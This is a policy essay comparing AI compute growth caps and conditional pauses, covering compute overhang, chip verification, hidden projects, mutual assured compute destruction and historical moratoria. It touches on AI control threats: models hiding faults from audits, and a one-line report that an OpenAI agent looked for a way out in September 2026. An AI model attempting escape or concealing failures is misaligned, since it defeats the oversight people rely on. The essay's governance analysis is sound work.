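A growth cap is the better design for someone who thinks alignment mostly means finding and fixing visible faults. It gives researchers a steady supply of slightly stronger models, each of which they can correct before the next arrives. The August study supports this view for failures that someone already knows how to measure. People who think the danger is very small may not want either rule. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, Belrose put the existential risk from technical alignment failure at 1 to 2 per cent, and worried more that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny.

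A conditional pause makes more sense if models can hide their failures, or if the first serious failure would be irreversible. Anthropic's failed audits are evidence that a model can have serious faults nobody notices before release. But a pause would help only if researchers could learn what they need from existing models. If they need help from much stronger ones, the pause should come later, just before AI becomes too capable to control. Waiting requires confidence that people can recognise that point before AI passes it, and that they can trust the stronger models' help.

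The most pessimistic view is that today's researchers can't solve alignment, with or without help from AI. Carlsmith attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a long halt in which people increase human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter humans. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to give up on alignment research in the meantime. He also expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, and he isn't confident that limits on compute would last that long.

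## What happens if a limit is evaded, breaks down or ends?

The more compute a limit holds back, the more a country or company gains by breaking it. That compute also lets AI advance abruptly once the limit ends, even if everyone agreed to end it.

### How large would the overhang be?

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs use all the compute available for them, and that available compute then doubles every year for five years, to 32 times the original amount. A pause keeps the largest legal run at its original size, so when it ends, developers could train a run 32 times as large. A growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year lets runs grow tenfold over the same period, so the possible jump when it ends is about threefold. If the rule also freezes chip production, developers have no extra compute with which to make such a jump.

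| Rule, after five years | Available compute | Largest legal run | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, chip production continues | 32 | 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.2 OOMs cap, chip production continues | 32 | 10 | 3.2-fold |
| Pause, chip stock frozen | 1 | 1 | none |

In general, the overhang after t years is

(h / g)ᵗ

where h is the factor by which available compute grows each year and g is the factor by which the limit grows. If g is at least as large as h, no gap opens.

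Compute overhang depends on whether a rule limits how many chips exist or only how they are used. A pause that also stops chip production creates no overhang, but a growth cap creates one whenever compute grows faster than the cap allows.

Freezing the number of chips would not stop algorithms from improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same chips could do what would once have taken 243 times as many. Developers would use those gains as they arrived unless the rule forbade it. If it did, the unused methods would form their own overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* finds this problem in Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in AI 2040. Under the plan, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country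 that broke the deal could use all the forbidden algorithms at once.

A 32-fold jump may be too high for a five-year pause, because companies buy many of their chips to train larger models and would order fewer if the pause stopped them from doing so. But chips that stay in use during a pause can still count as overhang. In the simplest American pause that the AI Futures Project considers, companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. They would earn money from those chips throughout the pause and could switch them to training when it ended.

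Meeting a release condition wouldn't make the jump safe, either. Researchers would have tested their methods on models from before the pause, and those methods might fail on a model from a training run 32 times as large.

The commenter who wanted the cap to run slightly faster than Moore's law was trying to avoid this. Moore's law is about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so the 0.2 target outpaces the improvement of a single chip. But the world also builds more chips each year. The AI 2040 scenario has total compute growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and at that rate a 0.2 cap would leave a 32-fold overhang after three years. To keep up, a cap would have to allow fivefold growth a year, which is how fast the largest training runs already grow. Without a limit on chip production, then, a cap either leaves an overhang or causes very little delay.

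The reply is that guarding an overhang of unused chips may be easier than solving alignment quickly. Chips are physical objects that need buildings and a lot of electricity, and governments have long experience of guarding such things. Nobody knows how to make alignment research finish by a given date. Accepting the overhang would be worthwhile if the guards succeeded, but they would have to succeed every day for as long as the rule lasted.

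Plan A would create a very large overhang on purpose. In the scenario, the United States and China pause software progress in about 2030 but keep making chips, so that they can later improve AI by using more hardware. Forethought calculates that total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

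How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast hardly makes things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a new danger.

The MIRI draft also limits the use of chips rather than their number. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country could abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can still use existing AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time.

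### What would inspectors have to check?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. Governments could control where chips go, change how manufacturers design them, or both. Under a growth cap or a pause, inspectors would have to find the chips, enter the data centres that hold them, and tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

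Scher and colleagues would look for chips using sales and shipping records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They want to locate old chips as well as track new ones, because enough unmonitored chips would be dangerous even if they were a small share of the total. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since each country would assume the other was hiding something.

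At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centres. Tamper-resistant features on the chips might later replace many of their visits and let owners use the chips more freely.

Telling training from use is harder, especially if neither country trusts the other's equipment. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system for this. Devices on a data centre's network cables record the traffic between machines, and the operator commits to the record so that nobody can alter it later. Inspectors then choose random parts of the record to examine in a room cut off from outside networks, where separate hardware can repeat the computations and compare the results. The system is meant to catch violations without exposing the owner's secrets. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out mistakes.

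Random checks work well against large violations. If 1 per cent of the recorded work is illegal, 300 random samples have about a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. Detecting smaller violations takes proportionally more samples.

A fixed limit is easier to check than one that changes. If nobody may train a frontier model, inspectors only have to confirm that a large data centre isn't training any models. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could prepare for this by developing equipment that restricts existing data centres to running models. Without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while.

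A growth cap allows frontier training up to a certain size, so inspectors would have to add up the operations in each run, perhaps across several months and sites, and compare the total with that year's limit. If an undercount led them to miss a run 30 per cent over the limit, the developer would be about seven months ahead of a limit that rises 58 per cent a year. The same error would hardly matter under the MIRI draft, since a run the size of Grok 4's would be 500 times its limit.

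But a pause can keep its compute limit constant only if algorithms stop improving. If their efficiency tripled every year, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. To check that researchers obey the ban on work that would improve algorithms, Scher and colleagues propose interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and examining the smaller training runs that remain legal. A new method in one of those runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

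Under a cap on raw compute, the limit would rise, so inspectors could keep focusing on the largest sites. But they would still have no grounds to act against a small cluster that better algorithms had made dangerous.

Much of the technology needed for verification is unfinished. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic and says inspectors could verify some things today and many more within a few years. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for a consortium to prototype the tools and for someone to build a fully verifiable data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks internal auditors and government enforcement should be enough for a rule that covered only American companies. A treaty would need stronger equipment, because a government can interfere with a data centre in ways a company probably can't.

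### Could a country hide enough chips?

Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres open to each other's inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, gives the authors' estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

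A country using the remaining 1.5 per cent in secret would, by the scenario's calculations, need well over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, because compute drives progress and a hidden project would have little of it. In one branch of the scenario, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research, so the legal developers have 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden project.

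The paper's rule of thumb, that ten times the compute means five times the speed, gives a rough check. With a two-hundredth of the legal developers' compute, the hidden project would take about 40 years to do what they do in one. A project with three million chips, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, would take about 12 years. Both figures stretch the rule beyond its intended range, but they agree with the claim of more than a decade.

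They also assume that the project doesn't benefit much from other people's discoveries. By the same rule, a leaked algorithm that made its chips ten times as productive would cut 12 years to less than two and a half. This is one reason Plan A improves AI mainly through hardware, since a rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a data centre. The authors also expect lie detectors and better monitoring to expose hidden projects over time.

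A hidden project of a given size is more dangerous under a pause than under a growth cap, because even a slow project eventually overtakes legal AI that has stopped improving, while one with few chips may never catch up if legal AI keeps advancing. Destroying most of the world's chips would remove the overhang but make any hidden chips more valuable, because a cluster of 100,000 could then be the largest in the world.

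One reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure is that public information falls far short of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence. Governments would have much better sources, including confidential sales records and intelligence, but they would have to rely on those sources to find most of the systems.

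Western records also cover a shrinking part of China's supply. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Inspectors would need reliable records from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and the United States would have to trust those records.

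Even good sales records don't always show who has a chip now or who is using it. In November 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring advanced Nvidia chips to China, his third such order that year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The American government also began to require permission for chip sales to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the threshold at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. A treaty that gave both countries access to each other's records should work better than a rule that China opposes, but inspectors would still start with incomplete records.

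One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make the location of large data centres irrelevant. This reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm and each could use it in secret. A third thought the danger was smaller, saying that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a small hidden project would gain little from most new methods, though a single exception could still let it run a superhuman AI.

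The estimates may also change. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September 2026.

### What if one country slows down alone?

A country that slows down alone needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, but its rivals can catch up. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered, so that progress would slow without new American work to copy.

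Other estimates range more widely. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future put Chinese models three to six months behind, based on public Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing them in pairs. Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might gain about six months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump claimed a much longer lead, of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. He gave no method. Public ratings leave out unreleased models, so estimates based on them could be too high or too low.

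A growth cap would use up the American lead over China more slowly than a halt. If China kept its present speed whatever the United States did, a lead of four to eight months would last four to eight months under a halt. It would last one to two years under a cap that slowed American progress by a third, as a compute cap would in the model by Ho and colleagues. Both periods would be longer if China depends on copying American work.

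The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could resume AI development at full speed if China came close to dominance. American companies would have plenty of chips ready, so an overhang would be useful to a country that paused alone. But the pause would then have a second release condition, controlled by China, that could end it whether or not anyone understood alignment.

American companies can't yet keep their models safe from theft by a foreign government, so racing ahead doesn't necessarily protect the American lead. China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. For that to work, companies would have to use the time to fix their security, and a limit on training would not by itself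 make them do so.

If an agreement covered only the two countries, they would face the same problem with other competitors. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement applies worldwide.

### The threat to destroy compute

If an international agreement leaves a large overhang, its members need a way to stop a country from using it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Plan A has a more formal version, mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips in them would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada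 on the same terms. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

Forethought doubts that this would work in time. With the overhang of the late 2030s, an intelligence explosion might be over within days, so a country would have to detect the violation, confirm it and destroy the data centres before then. The country that broke the agreement would also have prepared for the response. Adding a third power makes the arrangement even harder. If Europe divided its data centres between sites near the United States and sites near China, neither the United States nor China could stop Europe without the other's help.

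Forethought's greatest concern is that leaders would not carry out the threat. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal, since if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would lose its own. To stop the other side from rebuilding quickly, each country would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build more, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

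China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it holds 20 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States holds 35 per cent. Each country also stores some chips beyond the other's reach, in proportion to its compute before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent of the world's total and China had 8. If both carried out the threat, China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. If neither did, China would enter the new race much closer to the United States than it is today. Forethought also worries about China starting that close, because it thinks Chinese dominance would probably produce a single global dictator.

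Forethought suggests, among other options, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody would have the chance to recognise a false alarm first. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance a year of raising a convincing false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 18 per cent. The two countries don't yet have a reliable way to clear up such a mistake. In September 2026, their officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

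Threats of this kind could also encourage an attack before anyone has broken a rule. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* argues that the AI race already increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first, and calls current deterrence proposals unrealistic. It proposes making AI systems harder to destroy instead. This would protect them from a surprise attack but weaken Plan A's threat, which requires them to stay vulnerable. Some critics doubt that countries would accept such vulnerability. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes one who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada. thezvi thinks large enough economic gains for Canada could overcome this opposition.

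If the overhang were smaller, a less drastic threat would be enough. Forethought's alternative is to ban the construction of new compute and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. But adding hardware may be a safer way to advance AI than improving software. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in text people can read, while more efficient models may reason in internal numbers that people can't read. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured a similar plan, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and slower algorithmic progress, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years.

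Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments froze the chip supply and later found they needed more hardware to make AI safe, they could build it, though this would take time. If they started by building hardware and then found they couldn't enforce the deal, they would have to persuade the owners of data centres and factories worth a large part of the world economy to give them up.

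## What do earlier phase-downs and moratoria show?

Since the 1970s, governments have cut harmful emissions on a timetable, and governments or scientists have halted whaling and some kinds of biological research until certain conditions were met. They have also tightened, extended and lifted such limits. Climate policy is the most relevant precedent for the growth cap, because Nardo modelled the 0.2 target on the Paris agreement.

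### A ceiling and a rate

The Paris goal of holding warming well below 2°C limits an outcome and sets no yearly allowance for emissions. Governments can still derive a timetable from it, because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Every 1,000 billion tonnes adds a little under half a degree. Leaving aside other greenhouse gases, limiting further warming to half a degree would therefore leave a little over 1,000 billion tonnes for negotiators to divide among years and countries. The timetable has to end at net zero carbon dioxide emissions, because temperatures will keep rising until the world reaches that point, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025), a report from Britain's official climate advisers.

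An AI equivalent would start with the highest risk that people will accept, R, and a function f that gives the risk from a model trained with L operations. The highest permissible limit would then be the L at which

f(L) = R

Nobody knows how to calculate the danger of a training run, and compute alone couldn't determine it. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but two training runs of the same size can produce very different dangers, depending on the methods, the tasks the model learns and the safeguards around it. Algorithmic progress also changes the relation between compute and danger every year.

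Without f, nobody can say whether growth of 58 per cent a year is too fast or needlessly slow. A limit that rises at that rate will eventually pass any fixed ceiling. A growth cap that followed the Paris model would level off, just as cumulative carbon dioxide emissions level off when net emissions reach zero.

When readers doubted that anyone could enforce the 0.2 target, Nardo replied that the 2°C goal had faced similar problems but still helped people coordinate.

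The record on emissions gives this reply only modest support. The world emitted more carbon dioxide in 2024 than in 2015, the year countries adopted the Paris agreement. Emissions might have grown faster without the agreement, but nobody can observe that directly. Britain has cut its emissions substantially, but it began under a 2008 law, seven years before Paris. That law has binding numbers and an independent committee to check them, both of which the 0.2 target lacks.

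### Timetables that changed

Britain's Climate Change Act requires a cap, called a carbon budget, on total greenhouse gas emissions in each five-year period. The Climate Change Committee advises on the level, and once a budget is law, the government has to prepare policies to meet it. There are now seven budgets, covering the years to 2042. The table shows the first six, using figures from the committee and the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget*. The caps are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

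| Period | Cap | Change from previous cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | | Met, 1% to spare |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | −8% | Met, 14% to spare |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | −9% | Met, 15% to spare |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | −23% | Still running |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | −12% | |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | −44% | |

Britain met the first three budgets, but a recession and a pandemic helped, and the early caps fell slowly. The later budgets will better test whether the law can force large cuts. According to the London School of Economics, the committee had judged before 2025 that Britain was not on track for the fourth or fifth.

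New goals did change the schedule, but only in its later years. LSE notes that the sixth budget was the first to match Britain's target of net zero by 2050, and the government set it at the level the committee advised. The fourth and fifth budgets stayed at the levels Parliament had approved under an older, weaker target, so the steepest fall comes in 2033. Leaving the near-term caps unchanged protects companies that have planned around them. But if an AI regulator discovered a new danger and tightened only the distant limits, developers could continue as before during the years that mattered most.

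Britain also sets its budgets well in advance. The seventh, which the government had set by July 2026, starts in 2038. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow about 240-million-fold in those twelve years.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, lets countries change near-term limits much faster. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The treaty took effect in January 1989, and expert panels published their first reviews that year, according to a timeline from the United Nations Environment Programme. The US Environmental Protection Agency records that countries agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that they then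 moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

Expert panels still carry out major reviews of the Montreal Protocol at least every four years. Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021) quotes Megumi Seki of the treaty's secretariat describing "a step-by-step, not a cold-turkey approach". Members can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list without ratifying a new agreement. A tighter timetable agreed in 1990 took effect in 1991.

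Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good. By 2011 its members had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, and most had reached most of their goals well ahead of schedule, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). A fund helped developing countries pay for the change. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs and halons, both ozone-depleting substances, with countries that did not ratify it, as IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* explains.

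Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, which made the cuts much easier. But some of the substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, so countries had to phase those out too, and in 2007 they agreed to speed up that phase-out. Developers under a compute cap could similarly turn to better algorithms. These could be harder to restrict than a new chemical, which treaty members can name and add to a list, because a company can keep a new training method secret.

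### A halt that ended with containment

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked researchers around the world to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) worried that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might carry such material out of the laboratory. The first kind of experiment would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that replicates by itself. The scientists acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

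The scientists would wait to resume work until either someone had better evaluated the hazards or they had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They could therefore resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, as long as they could contain them.

Everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes some of the pressure to comply, which came from Britain's Medical Research Council, which essentially banned the experiments, and from a company that sold the necessary enzymes with a printed notice that customers must not use them for such work.

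In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Peterson quotes Berg's recollection that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Participants could then keep the most dangerous work on hold while letting the rest go ahead.

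*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary precautions such as laboratory coats and a ban on eating to airlocks, showers and treatment of outgoing air. Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants also wanted bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, later required some experiments to use a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside.

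Turning these principles into rules took longer than agreeing on them. In mid-1975 an NIH committee drafted guidelines that many scientists thought were weaker than the Asilomar recommendations, and 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. NIH issued the guidelines in mid-1976, about two years after the original letter, and experiments then resumed.

Most of the evidence about safety came after Asilomar, where the scientists admitted that they knew little about how long laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and NIH relaxed the rules. That order is encouraging for anyone who wants to restart AI development under strong safeguards before researchers fully understand alignment. But the comparison is limited because an AI agent can look for a way out, as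 OpenAI's did in September 2026, and a weakened bacterium can't.

### A halt that outlasted its scientific assessment

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), an organisation of governments that regulates whaling, voted in 1982 to stop commercial hunting from the 1986 season. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, one reason was that members could not agree on safe catch limits because the data were too uncertain, and another was that they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The California Coastal Commission (2010) recounts that a public campaign also helped win the votes.

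IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero, in what looked like a conditional pause. The commission would keep the rule under review using "the best scientific advice", assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and then consider setting other limits. But the text did not oblige members to allow whaling again if the scientists found that some stocks could support it.

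The scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catches that accounted for poor data, and the commission accepted it. In July 1992 members agreed to extend the ban only until the following April, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that a return to commercial whaling seemed closer.

Members then agreed that they also needed an inspection scheme before anyone could resume hunting. This was reasonable, since a safe limit does little good if nobody enforces it. But they spent years arguing over observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes but lost 23 to 29, with five abstentions. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse.

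The whaling moratorium has now lasted about 40 years. Countries that opposed whaling on principle had no reason to lift it even if scientists could better estimate safe catches. A pause on AI could continue for similar reasons, particularly if leaders added political goals to the conditions for ending it. The whaling moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes to start and needs the same share to end, so a minority can now keep it in place. Under the MIRI draft, either of two countries could prevent the halt from ending.

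### A pause that came back as a ban

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. In October 2014, after safety incidents at American laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials planned six months for expert deliberation and three to write it.

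The US funding pause for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017, the day the health department issued a framework for reviewing risky projects before funding them. Some scientists still doubted that the benefits outweighed the dangers, as Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported, but the condition for ending the pause didn't require their agreement.

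The pause affected only 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which relays a New York Times interview with the head of NIH. NIH ordered some scientists with existing federal grants to stop work, but the government could only encourage scientists without federal funding to do the same. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects reviewed under the framework that replaced the pause.

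In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, to last at least until officials completed a new policy. The order gave them 120 days, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, but they took more than 14 months. Their policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets no condition for lifting the ban. Stopping privately funded work would need further legislation.

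A pause that ends when officials adopt a policy can lead to permission, as one did in 2017, or to prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act allows either outcome, since a new department would write the rules that end its development pause.

### How far the comparison goes

| Case | What it limited | Rule for revising or ending it | Duration | Compliance | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
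| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Expert reviews at least every four years; members can tighten the timetable | Since 1989 | Consumption down about 98% by 2011 | Substitutes, funding and trade restrictions helped preserve it |
| UK carbon budgets | Total greenhouse gas emissions | New five-year budgets on a committee's advice | Since 2008, with budgets to 2042 | First three budgets met | A legal duty and regular outside assessment |
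| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | About two years | Universal, according to the National Library of Medicine | NIH containment guidelines ended it |
| Whaling moratorium | Commercial catches | Scientific review, then a three-quarters vote | About 40 years so far | Some countries whaled despite it | Disagreement over inspection and over whaling itself |
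| Gain-of-function pause | Federal funding for some virus experiments | Adoption of a new policy | 38 months | Exemptions for ten of 21 projects | A review framework ended it |

The three halts show that when an activity is stopped for a scientific reason, the decision to restart it may not be scientific. The DNA and gain-of-function halts ended when officials issued rules, not because researchers had proved the work safe. The whaling moratorium continued even after scientists had developed a way to set safe catches. Five well-known cases can't show how often a temporary halt becomes permanent.

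Competition would make an AI pause harder to maintain than the moratoria on whaling and recombinant DNA. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Japan left the IWC to do so in 2019, but neither threatened the security of countries that didn't hunt whales. If one country kept training frontier models during a pause, its rivals might feel they had to resume. The DNA moratorium also faced little commercial pressure, because the new techniques had no practical applications yet, as Berg and colleagues noted at Asilomar. The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent, since its ban on trading CFCs with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries outside an AI agreement, but this would work only while those countries couldn't make enough of their own.

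AI also moves much faster than the institutions in these cases. If experts reviewed AI limits every four years, as they do under the Montreal Protocol, then at the present rate the largest training runs would grow 625-fold between reviews. Under the 0.2 target they would grow about sixfold, but effective compute would still rise about 500-fold if algorithmic progress continued to triple efficiency each year. Reviewers would probably have to meet several times a year and be able to change the limits immediately.

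Inspectors can't measure a model's danger the way they count whales or weigh chemicals. Gain-of-function research is a closer comparison, because officials have to judge what an experiment might produce. Even narrow definitions can be applied too broadly. The 2014 pause was not supposed to cover ordinary testing of naturally occurring viruses, but the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said her stop-work order included surveillance of circulating flu, as KBIA (2014) reported.

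The 2026 policy lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, but prohibits funding only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Scientists must declare in writing whether their project meets this definition. Each year, an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not. Governments could check AI developers' declarations in a similar way, but the auditors would need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to recognise a dangerous ability the developer had missed.

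## Which design can win political support and keep it?

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow AI down, and some members of Congress demanded a halt. Their best-known proposals don't set a fixed yearly growth rate, which may seem odd because companies would give up much less under a growth cap than under a conditional pause.

Companies could keep releasing better models and increasing their revenue under a cap, so they would have less reason to fight it than a pause. Governments could also compromise on the growth rate. If one country wants growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and another wants 0.3, they can settle on 0.2, but there is no obvious halfway point between pausing and not pausing. Since growth never stops under a cap, no government would have to defend a decision to restart it.

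Lobbyists could always push for a higher permitted growth rate, though. A company could describe a change from 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year as a small adjustment. Training runs could then double every year instead of growing by 58 per cent, and after ten years the limit would be ten times as high as under the original rule.

A legal limit can also look like official permission. If a developer stayed just under the cap and its model caused a disaster, it would point out that it had obeyed the law. Amodei argues, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care.

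A pause is easier to explain than a cap. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) takes its title from independent senator Bernie Sanders' description of his bill, although the bill would stop advanced development rather than slow it. The public could also recognise violations more easily. During a pause, any new frontier model would be suspicious, while under a cap people would need an inspector to tell them whether a new model was legal.

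A pause would concentrate the losses on a few companies. They would lose their main source of growth, would know roughly how much money they were losing, and could spend heavily to end the pause. Everyone else would share the benefit, but nobody could show that the pause had prevented a catastrophe. If the pause worked, there would also be fewer alarming incidents to remind voters why they had supported it.

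### What company leaders mean by pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324 and named Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among them.

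People could sign the open letter without wanting AI to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A growth cap, a pause or a long safety test would all fit that definition, so the signatures can't count as support for any one of them in particular.

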